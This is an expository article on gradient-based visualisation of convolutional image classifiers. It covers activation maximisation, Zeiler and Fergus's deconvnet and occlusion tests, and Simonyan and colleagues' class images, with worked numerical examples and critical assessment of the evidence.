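# Saliency maps, class images and the all-convolutional network: gradient-based visualisation of image classifiers since 2013

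## Image classifiers, gradients and visualisation before 2013

An image classifier is a program that scores each name on a fixed list by how well the name fits a picture. From 2012 the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, or ConvNets. A training procedure sets a ConvNet's millions of numerical weights from labelled examples, and reading those weights one by one explains very little. Gradient-based visualisation methods turn the information in the weights into pictures. They run a signal backwards through a trained network, from an output or an inner unit to the pixels, and display the result.

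The methods took their modern form in late 2013. In November, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected the activity of inner units back to pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. In December, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the plain gradient to produce both artificial images that maximise a class score and saliency maps, which mark the influential pixels of a single photograph. Both papers built on earlier work with other kinds of model, and both assume that readers know how a ConvNet works.

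### From pixels to class scores

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the ConvNet that both 2013 papers started from. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights. To apply a filter to a patch of the image, the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. For patches of equal overall strength, the sum is highest where the patch looks most like the filter. The filter then moves four pixels (its stride) and the layer computes the next sum, repeating this until the filter has covered the image. This process is called convolution. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a slanted edge does so anywhere in the image,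 and the layer needs few weights. Each of the five convolutional layers contains at most 1% of the network's 60 million parameters.

Each sum then goes through a rectifier, or ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose it because it speeds up training. A small test network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with the older S-shaped function tanh. For visualisation, the ReLU's derivative matters more than its speed. The derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a signal sent backwards through a ReLU is either left unchanged or set to zero.

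Max-pooling follows some of the layers and keeps only the largest value in each small region (3 by 3 in this network). A feature can then shift by a pixel or so without much effect on the layers above, but the network loses some precision about where the feature was.

The later convolutional layers do the same to the outputs of the layers below them. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the layer before. The last of them has 1000 units, one for each class, and their values are the class scores, also known as logits. The score of class c for image I has the symbol S_c(I). A final step, the softmax, turns all the scores together into probabilities that add up to one:

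P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The probability of a class, P_c, can change even when its score, S_c, does not. If two classes have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to 0 raises that probability to 0.95. A method that tracks P_c therefore also picks up changes in the scores of rival classes, unlike one that tracks S_c.

### Derivatives with respect to weights and to pixels

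Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. For each labelled image, a loss function measures how badly the output fits the label. In this kind of network, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed. The training program then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of images.

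What makes this affordable is the chain rule. The influence of a weight deep in the network is a product of local influences along the route from that weight to the output, summed over all the routes there are, and a single sweep from the output backwards collects these products for all the weights at once. A network with two pixels is small enough to do by hand. It has three hidden units and one score:

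h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

S = 2h1 − h2 + 3h3

For the image x = (3, 1), the hidden units take the values 2, 1 and 0, and the score S is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. In the backward pass, the derivatives of S with respect to the outputs of the three units are 2, −1 and 3. The 2 and the −1 pass through their ReLUs unchanged because the inputs to those units were positive. The 3 becomes 0 because the input to h3 was −2.

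From this point the sweep can end at either the weights or the pixels. The unit h1 multiplies x1 by a weight of 1, and the derivative of S with respect to that weight is 2 · x1 = 6. Pixel x1 affects the score only through h1, so the derivative of S with respect to x1 is 2 · 1 = 2. Pixel x2 acts through both h1 and h2, so its derivative is 2 · (−1) + (−1) · 1 = −3. The pair (2, −3) is the input gradient. Brightening x1 by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, and brightening x2 by the same amount lowers it by 0.3.

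Training holds the images fixed and computes the derivatives of a loss with respect to the weights, which show how to alter the network. Gradient-based visualisation keeps the trained weights fixed and computes derivatives with respect to the pixels, usually of a class score or of a single unit. These derivatives show how the score or unit depends on the image, and one can either display them or use them to alter the image step by step. The computation is otherwise the same, so anyone who can train a ConvNet already has the software to visualise it.

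### Why the question became pressing in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1000 categories. After the first year they kept the test labels hidden, so entrants had to submit their answers to a server. In the classification task each photograph carries one label and no indication of where the object is. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

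In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the entry by Krizhevsky and colleagues had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven ConvNets, but a single ConvNet had an error of only 18.2%. The runner-up combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features. Most of the field then trusted this approach, partly because people could explain why it worked. In a prologue to the later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in the *Communications of the ACM*, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had, at about that time, rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

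The 2012 result settled which approach was more accurate but did not resolve the complaint about insight. Zeiler and Fergus, who worked with the winning approach, repeated the complaint a year later. They called the lack of understanding "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and added that, in practice, people could improve the networks only by trial and error without knowing how they work.

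First-layer filters could already be shown as pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the 96 in their network, which show coloured blobs and stripes of various widths and directions. This is possible because a first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour of the patch it covers, so the filter is itself a small colour image. The same method doesn't work for the second layer, where each filter measures 5 by 5 by 48 and the 48 channels are the outputs of first-layer filters after rectification, normalisation and pooling. Those 48 channels can't be printed as colours, and the weights describe combinations of filter outputs rather than anything in a photograph.

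### The input that excites a unit most

A way past the first layer had existed since June 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed what they called activation maximisation. Instead of looking at the weights of a unit, they looked for the input to which it responds most strongly. With θ for the fixed weights and h_ij for the activation of unit i in layer j, the problem is

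x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint holds the overall size ‖x‖ of the input at a constant ρ. Without it, the answer could be meaningless even for a first-layer unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels and grows without limit as the contrast increases. Under the constraint, the answer for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter, so the method agrees with the older one where that one works. For higher layers, Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels, computed the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, moved the image in that direction, rescaled it to the average size of the training examples, and repeated these steps until the activation stopped rising. By activation they meant the sum that enters the unit, before its S-shaped output function.

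They tried this on two types of network that had learned without labels, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders. The training data were handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, and patches from natural photographs, at 12 by 12 pixels. Third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes that resembled pieces of digits or whole ones, and some units trained on photographs produced corners. Most runs from nine random starting images ended in roughly the same picture, which surprised them because such a function may have more than one peak. They also found that a network should not be judged by its first layer alone, since one deep belief network had first-layer filters that looked poor but sensible edge and grating detectors in its second layer.

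On photographic patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different runs of the search no longer converged to a single answer. Size alone cannot be the reason, because the digit images had more pixels. Erhan and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the greater variety of the patches. This made the method less promising for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They expected that convolutional networks might produce good pictures again, but left the experiment for later.

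A single best input also doesn't show how far the image can change before the unit stops responding, a weakness that Zeiler and Fergus later criticised. The Stanford web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* had tried to address this by placing a second picture beside a unit's best input, showing directions in which the input can change with little effect. Zeiler and Fergus doubted that this would work for higher layers, because the calculation treats the response around its peak as a simple quadratic curve.

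Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) worked at a larger scale in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with nine layers and a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. The network was not strictly a ConvNet, because its filters did not share weights across positions. They wanted to see whether a unit for faces would form without labels, and they had to search for it. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces, and checked how well each unit separated the faces from the rest, trying 20 thresholds per unit. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. They then computed the optimal input for that unit, with the image's norm fixed at 1, and the result looks like a face. The same procedure produced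 a cat face and a human body.

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the 81.7% figure. This can't explain most of the gain, though, because the same search in a network with random weights reached only 67.0%. When frames in which a face detector had found a face were removed from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned something about faces from the videos. The picture is weaker evidence than these results because it shows a single unit, chosen for its response to faces, that was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the test images.

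Simonyan and colleagues saw that nobody needs to search for the unit that represents a class in a classifier trained with labels. The last layer of such a network is built with one unit per class, so anyone who wants a picture of the class "goose" already knows which score to maximise.

### The gradient as an explanation of one decision

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) addressed why a classifier gives a particular answer for a particular case. Optimal inputs do not explain this, because they describe a unit in general. The usual tools of the time ranked input features by their importance over a whole dataset. The paper used a toy problem, in which one class fills a triangle, to show how much such a ranking can hide. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but near two of the triangle's three sides only one of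 them determines the answer.

For a classifier with two classes that outputs a probability p(x) of the positive one, they defined the explanation of a case x₀ as the local gradient:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The result has one entry per input feature. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows how strongly. The definition does not use the correct answer, so it can explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

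The main test came from drug research, where chemists want to know whether a compound causes mutations. A classifier learned to predict this from 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and gradients were then computed for 4,512 others. Existing chemical knowledge provided an independent check on the gradients, which is rarely available for images. Ten substructures in the data were already known to promote mutations, and nine of them ranked near the top of the 142 by average gradient. Five substructures known to have the opposite effect had an average rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also showed that the substructure epoxide raised the predicted risk for most compounds but not for steroids, an exception that the averages hid and that chemists had reported in 1983.

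In another experiment, Baehrens and colleagues came very close to producing a saliency map. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. Its output was not a probability, so they fitted a smoother classifier that agreed with it on 98% of the test images, and took the gradient of that classifier instead. The gradient for a "two", displayed as an image, shows the strokes one would have to add or remove to turn it into an "eight".

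They acknowledged that the gradient is zero where the probability is at its maximum, so the method gives no explanation where the classifier is most confident. Second derivatives can help in some of these cases by showing which features matter, though not in which direction. They don't help where the probability is flat. The experiments included no photographs or ConvNets, and the largest inputs had 256 values.

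By the time of the ImageNet result, two procedures used the derivative with respect to the input, and they addressed different questions. Erhan and Le had asked what input a unit responds to most. For the output units of a classifier, this becomes the question of what a class looks like to the network, which concerns the network alone and involves no photograph. Baehrens had asked which features of a given case the answer depends on. For a ConvNet, that means which part of an image drove its score. Zeiler and Fergus, the first of the 2013 authors to publish, began with the units between the input and the output.

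## November 2013: deconvolutional networks and the occlusion test

A unit in the middle of a ConvNet reduces a patch of a photograph to a single number, its activation. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what in the patch had produced that number. They used a deconvnet, which takes one activation computed for a real photograph and maps it back to the pixels, whereas activation maximisation, the method of Erhan and colleagues, builds a new image from random pixels.

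*Deconvolutional Networks*, published by Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues in 2010, introduced a network that learned image features without labels. It learned by reconstructing its training images from its own filters, so it ran from features to pixels, the opposite direction to a ConvNet. The 2013 deconvnet also runs from features to pixels, but it is not trained and instead uses the filters of an already trained ConvNet.

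### From one activation back to the pixels

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, which is the grid of its responses at all positions in the image. The user picks one activation in one feature map and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then works down through the layers, unpooling, rectifying and filtering at each one.

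Max-pooling can't be reversed exactly, because it keeps only the largest value in each region. However, the forward pass can record where that value was, and these records are called switches. For example, the 2 by 2 region (1, 5; 2, 0), written row by row, pools to 5, and its switch records "top right". If a value of 3 arrives at this region on the way back, unpooling puts it at the top right and fills the rest with zeros, which gives (0, 3; 0, 0). Unpooling doesn't use the region's original values. The 3 depends on the chosen activation and the layers above, and is placed using the switch recorded from the photograph.

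Switches date from a 2011 version of the unsupervised network. Zeiler (2014) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, that they let one filter fit many shapes because they are computed afresh for every image. Edges differ only in direction and size, but larger structures such as corners and junctions come in so many shapes that giving each its own filter would take an exponential number of filters.

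Next, the deconvnet rectifies the returning signal by passing it through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The argument for this is that feature maps are never negative after the forward ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. Backpropagation instead blocks the signal wherever the forward input was negative, whatever the sign of the signal itself. In the two-pixel example, the values 2, −1 and 3 return to the three ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks only the 3, because unit h3 was inactive, and gives the gradient (2, −3). The deconvnet blocks only the −1 and gives the pixels (−1, 1). Both signs are reversed because the deconvnet lets the signal through h3, which contributed nothing to the score.

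In the version of their paper published at the 2014 ECCV computer vision conference, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that their procedure was similar to backpropagating a single strong activation, except that it used a different rule at the ReLU and omitted contrast normalisation, a step that rescales responses across feature maps. Simonyan and colleagues had by then worked out the relation between the two procedures in detail. Zeiler and Fergus added in a footnote that they had tried the backpropagation rule at the ReLU and found the pictures "significantly less clear". They were judging how the pictures looked, and a clearer picture isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the network.

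The last of the three operations is filtering. In the forward pass, a filter reduces a patch of values to a weighted sum. The deconvolutional network uses the transposed filter, which spreads one number over a patch in proportion to the same weights, and adds the patches where they overlap. This is done by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and then convolving as usual. The output becomes the input to the layer below, and the three operations repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. An activation in layer 5 goes through five such cycles, three of which include undoing a pooling step.

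The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which structures stand out or fade according to how much they contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus stress that these projections are not samples from the model. They needed to make this clear because the 2010 network was a generative model, which could produce new images from randomly chosen feature values. If a projection contains a dog's face, the photograph contained one too, and the projection shows which parts of it the unit responded to.

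### Nine pictures for each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to an eight-layer network closely modelled on the one by Krizhevsky and colleagues. They trained it on the 1.3 million photographs of the 2012 ImageNet competition, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. Then they ran a separate set of 50,000 validation photographs through it and chose feature maps at random in layers 2 to 5. For each map they found the nine strongest activations, projected each one separately, and printed the projections beside the patches of the photographs they came from. Showing nine gives some idea of how much the input can vary while the feature map still responds.

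The maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 maps were more specific to particular classes, with one responding to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. Layer 5 maps responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The projections also exaggerated the parts that help to tell classes apart, such as dogs' eyes and noses.

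One map in layer 5 best shows the value of projecting activations rather than just cropping photographs. Its nine patches seem to have little in common, but the projections leave out the objects in the foreground and show the grass behind them. Someone with only the patches would have looked for the common factor among the objects.

These descriptions were made by eye. Nobody measured how often the dog-face map responds to something else, and the nine strongest activations in 50,000 photographs may not resemble ordinary ones. A separate test supports the general claim that higher layers tolerate more variation. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs, small changes greatly changed the features of layer 1 but had a much smaller effect on those of layer 7. The output was stable under shifts and enlargement but generally not under rotation.

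They also followed feature maps through training by projecting the strongest activation after 1, 2, 5 and more passes through the data, up to 64. The lower layers settled within a few passes, but the upper ones took shape only after 40 to 50. They saw this as a reason to train a network until it has fully converged. Some of the pictures change abruptly from one stage to the next because a different photograph had begun to produce the strongest activation.

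### Repairing the 2012 network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to look for faults, so that people could improve ConvNets by more than trial and error. They found two in the architecture of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Its second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture the detail, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of four pixels.

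They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new pictures had no visible aliasing, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". The error fell as well:

| Single network | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of Krizhevsky and colleagues, retrained | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 by 7 filters, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
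| The same, with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Six of the new networks combined reached a top-5 test error of 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for the five-network combination that Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained on the same data.

An improvement of 1.6 points for a single network is substantial, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. The new model also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where the original had sparse ones because it was split across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus also didn't compare the change they based on the pictures with changes made without them, though the last row of the table reports one of these. Adding more filters, which the pictures hadn't suggested, brought a further half a point.

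The method got its best publicity from the 2013 ImageNet competition. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Zeiler and Fergus entered as a team with five networks and had a top-5 error of 13.5%. Zeiler also entered alone as Clarifai and won, with 11.7% on the competition's own data and 11.2% with extra training data. In the descriptions of both entries, the entrants say that deconvnet pictures helped them choose the architecture, and Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the competition, repeat this for the winner. But Andrew Howard reached 13.6% by adding transformed copies of the training images and combining networks at several resolutions, and he mentions no visualisation in his description. The pictures were evidently useful to the entrants who had them, but it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the winning margin they account for.

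### Covering the image with a grey square

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph "dog" might be recognising the dog, or it might be relying on the lawn and the lead. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the photograph and ran the network again at each position. They plotted the results as maps in which each point corresponds to a position of the square. One map shows the probability of the correct class, another shows the most probable label, and a third shows the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

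They show three examples. The first is a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square the top label remains "Pomeranian", but when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible, the label changes to "tennis ball". In the second, a picture of a car, the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", depends most on the wheel, although the strongest layer-5 feature map responds to text on the bodywork. The third is an Afghan hound in a scene with several other objects. The strongest feature map responds to faces, but the classifier depends on the dog. As the square moves, the top label changes to other breeds and to "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

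Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and doesn't just use the broad context of the scene. The maps support this for these three photographs. The grass detector in layer 5 doesn't contradict it, because a network can compute background features that don't determine the label. Three photographs can't show whether background features determine the label for the other 997 classes.

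The occlusion test can also be used to check the deconvnet. The deconvnet needs the weights and a rule for sending signals backwards through each layer, and a poor rule can produce a misleading picture. The occlusion test changes the input and records how the network responds, with no backward pass or gradient, so errors in the deconvnet's rule for the ReLU can't affect it. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the two methods into separate families because occlusion treats the network as a black box, while the deconvnet uses its internal structure.

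The two methods agreed. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, activity in the feature map dropped sharply, and Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other projections too. The test is good evidence about location but weaker evidence about detail, because covering a dog's whole face can't confirm that the unit responds to the particular edges around the eyes shown in the projection. The test also covers only the strongest map in layer 5 for each of three photographs, whereas the published projections come from layers 2 to 5.

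The grey square can itself affect the result, because ConvNets are very sensitive to edges and a plain square adds four of them to the picture. Grün and colleagues found in their experiments that the colour of the square affects which regions appear important. Their software therefore lets the user choose the colour or fill the square with random pixel values, as Zhou and colleagues had done in 2014 to avoid accidentally introducing new features. Rival classes also affect the class map, because it records a probability rather than a class score, but they don't affect the map of layer-5 activity.

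### The same part of the face in five dogs

Older recognition systems often had an explicit mechanism for matching parts, so that the left eye in one picture corresponded to the left eye in another. A ConvNet has none. Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to ask whether it had learned something equivalent. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i, let x_i be the list of feature values in a given layer and x̃_i the same list after covering. The difference is

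ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

Only the sign of each entry matters, because it shows whether covering the part lowered or raised that feature. For each pair of dogs, they counted the features whose signs disagreed. A low score means that hiding the left eye, for instance, affects the features in much the same way in each dog. They also covered random parts of the dogs for comparison.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
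|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the scores for the eyes are clearly lower than those for random parts. The result for the nose is less certain because its range overlaps with the range for random parts. In layer 7 the differences almost disappear. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

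The experiment compared only ten pairs of images, drawn from five frontal portraits of dogs. Position could also explain part of the effect more simply, because layer 5 still retains information about position and the dogs' left eyes are probably in roughly the same place in each portrait. If the random squares fell in different places from one dog to the next, they would produce less consistent changes even in a network that did not represent eyes. The authors claimed only "some degree of correspondence", and the ECCV version omits the experiment.

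### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

The switches come from one forward pass, so every projection is tied to one image. A January 2013 experiment in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives some indication of how much the switches matter. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) replaced max-pooling with a random choice among the activations in each region, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They then used a deconvnet to project third-layer feature maps for a picture of a horse. The projections resembled those from max-pooling, with small local distortions. When they gave every position in a region the same chance instead, almost all of the image structure disappeared, especially if they did this in the lower layers. Average pooling, which has no largest value to locate, left no discernible structure.

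The random choice is made in the forward pass, so it alters the activations as well as the switches, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. But the trained filters were the same throughout, and they did not produce a recognisable horse on their own. A sharp outline in a projection therefore comes partly from the photograph, through the switches. *Striving for Simplicity*, the December 2014 paper that introduced guided backpropagation, likewise concludes that the deconvnet does not directly visualise learned features, and that without max-pooling it fails to give sharp pictures of the higher layers.

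Zeiler and Fergus themselves state the other limit, which is that a projection shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer. In their occlusion examples, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to text in the car photograph, while the class depended on the wheel. In the Afghan hound photograph it responded to faces, while the class depended on the dog. The two differed because the classifier combines many feature maps. A projection of the strongest activation can therefore show correctly what its unit responds to and still point to the wrong part of the photograph as the reason for the label.

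## December 2013: images that maximise a class score

A class score combines the feature maps of the whole network, so visualising the score doesn't require choosing one map. Simonyan and colleagues at the University of Oxford visualised class scores with two methods. The first, which they called class model visualisation, builds an artificial picture that gets a high score for a chosen class, such as "goose" or "lemon". It needs no photograph, and the picture it produces is called a class image for short.

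The technique applies Erhan and colleagues' activation maximisation to an output unit of a classifier. As far as the Oxford team knew, nobody had yet tried it on a ConvNet trained on ImageNet.

Their network was ordinary for its time. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the other four with 256 each, followed by two fully connected layers of 4096 units and an output layer of 1000 class scores. They trained it on the 1.2 million photographs of the 2013 ImageNet competition (ILSVRC-2013), using the software of Krizhevsky and colleagues, and set random parts of the photographs to zero to add variety. On the validation photographs, its top-1 error was 39.7% and its top-5 error was 17.7%, slightly better than the 40.7% and 18.2% of a single network by Krizhevsky and colleagues.

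### The objective and the search

For a class c, the class image is the image I that solves

arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily this sum counts against the score. The Oxford group subtracted the average training photograph before training, so a pixel value of zero means "average for this position", not black, and ‖I‖² measures how far the image departs from the average photograph. Erhan and colleagues had fixed ‖I‖ in advance. The penalty lets it vary, but a larger ‖I‖ is favoured only if the score rises by more than the penalty.

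With plain gradient ascent, the search has these steps:

1. Start from the zero image.
2. Run the network forward to compute S_c.
3. Backpropagate from S_c to the pixels to get the input gradient.
4. Step uphill by adding η times the gradient to the image, where η is a small step size.
5. Shrink the image by the penalty, subtracting 2ηλ times the image as it stood before step 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the score minus the penalty stops rising.
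7. Add the average training photograph, which restores ordinary pixel values for display.

The factor 2λ in step 5 comes from the derivative of λ‖I‖², which is 2λI. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) implements the same kind of penalty by multiplying the image by a number slightly below one at every step. The Oxford paper gives no values for λ, the step size or the number of steps, so nobody can reproduce its pictures exactly from the text.

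### What the penalty does

A linear score is simple enough to solve by hand. Take an image with two pixels and a score S = w·I with weights w = (3, −1), so that S = 3x1 − x2. The gradient of this score is w everywhere. The search stops where the pull of the penalty cancels it, that is, where w − 2λI = 0, which gives

I = w / (2λ)

With λ = 0.5 the class image is (3, −1), which equals the weights. Its score is 10 and its penalty is 5. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, the search passes through (1.5, −0.5), (2.25, −0.75) and (2.625, −0.875), halving the remaining distance each time.

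Without the penalty, every step would add another (1.5, −0.5) and the score would rise without limit. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) gives the same reason for limiting the size of the input. ReLUs don't stop the score from growing with the image. In the two-pixel example with three hidden units, doubling the image from (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the score from 3 to 6.

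In the linear case λ controls only the contrast. Raising it to 1 gives (1.5, −0.5), which is the same picture at half the contrast. In a ConvNet λ can also affect the pattern, because the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off during the optimisation.

The penalty ‖I‖² does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth outline and a field of speckle with the same pixel values incur the same penalty. Yosinski and colleagues point out that it does discourage a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Because the values are squared, one pixel at 10 adds as much as a hundred pixels at 1.

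Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, interpret the penalty as an assumption that pixel values follow a bell curve centred on the average photograph. On that assumption, the most probable image is the average photograph, and each pixel's value is independent of its neighbours'. In real photographs, however, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. They also show that a search from random pixels without such an assumption can produce an image that a network labels "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like fine-grained noise. The squared penalty only limits the strength of such noise, and later methods added constraints that target it specifically.

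### Scores or probabilities

It may seem more natural to maximise the probability P_c, since that is the network's final output. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score because a search can also raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other classes. The formula for the gradient shows how. The logarithm of P_c rises and falls with P_c and is easier to differentiate:

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_j exp(S_j)

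∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_j P_j ∇S_j

The second line is the gradient of the class's own score minus the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent formula for the training loss, −log P_c, where c is the correct class.

The subtracted average can even reverse the direction of the search. Suppose class a has the score 3x1 − x2 from the linear case, and its only rival, class b, has the score 4x1. At the zero image both scores are 0 and both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient of log P_a is then

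(3, −1) − ½(3, −1) − ½(4, 0) = (−0.5, −0.5)

Adding this to the image lowers the score of class a from 0 to −1 and the score of class b from 0 to −2. The probability of class a therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73 even though its score falls. The resulting picture is shaped more by lowering the score of b than by raising the score of a.

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising P_c. They report that the results were "not visually prominent" and take this as confirmation of their reasoning, though they don't print any of these pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reported better pictures from maximising scores, but offered a second possible explanation, that the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

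That explanation is plausible, because the gradient of P_c equals the gradient of log P_c multiplied by P_c. If 1000 classes start out equally likely, P_c is 0.001, so the first steps are a thousandth of the size they would be with log P_c. A probability also can't exceed 1, so any image with a penalty above 1 is worse than the zero image, whereas a score has no upper limit. A λ that suits scores could therefore leave the image for P_c very faint, which would also fit the description "not visually prominent". The Oxford paper doesn't mention adjusting λ for this comparison.

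Later results are mixed. Maximising log P_c removes the tiny factor but keeps the influence of the rival classes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) obtained good pictures with log P_c, so rival classes don't always spoil the result. However, its search ran through a separately trained image generator, which kept the pictures realistic. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent of log P_c worked no better than the raw probabilities, and adds that a strong generative model fixes the problem. The Oxford explanation therefore remains credible for searches that constrain the image only weakly, but the 2013 experiment alone can't establish it.

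An image with a high score for class c may have an even higher score for another class. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that maximising the score for "hartebeest", for instance, is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The class image may then show only the features they share.

The same choice arises when explaining a network's answer for a single photograph. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared explanations for the three highest-scoring classes of a photograph. When those classes were alike, such as breeds of dog, the score-based explanations looked very similar, but the probability-based ones looked rather different. For such explanations, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. Part of the difficulty is that the softmax depends only on the differences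 between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The twelve published pictures

The paper shows class images for twelve of the 1000 classes: dumbbell, cup, dalmatian, bell pepper, lemon, husky, washing machine, computer keyboard, kit fox, goose, limousine and ostrich. None of them looks like a photograph of one object. Simonyan and colleagues note in the caption that a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. Yosinski and colleagues called the 2013 images "slightly discernible" and listed the typical faults of such images, including extreme pixel values and repeated motifs with no overall structure.

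Some repetition is to be expected because a ConvNet applies the same filters at every position. A second piece of bell pepper elsewhere in the image can excite the same features again and raise the score further. A search that changes pixels separately can add such pieces more easily than it can arrange them into one pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a network that yields scattered pieces of pepper has learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local features such as shiny green skin. The class image doesn't show which, because the search might produce scattered pieces in either case. According to *VITAL* (2025), newer methods still have trouble with repetitive patterns on modern architectures.

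Simonyan and colleagues judged their pictures "understandable" by looking at them. They printed each one with its class name, so readers knew what to look for, and didn't test whether anyone could name the class without the caption. They also didn't test whether viewers learn anything true about the model, such as whether studying the goose image helps someone predict which photographs of geese the network will get wrong. Researchers ran tests with human viewers only on later forms of feature visualisation. The paper also doesn't say how the twelve classes were chosen, or how the scores of the class images compare with those of real photographs.

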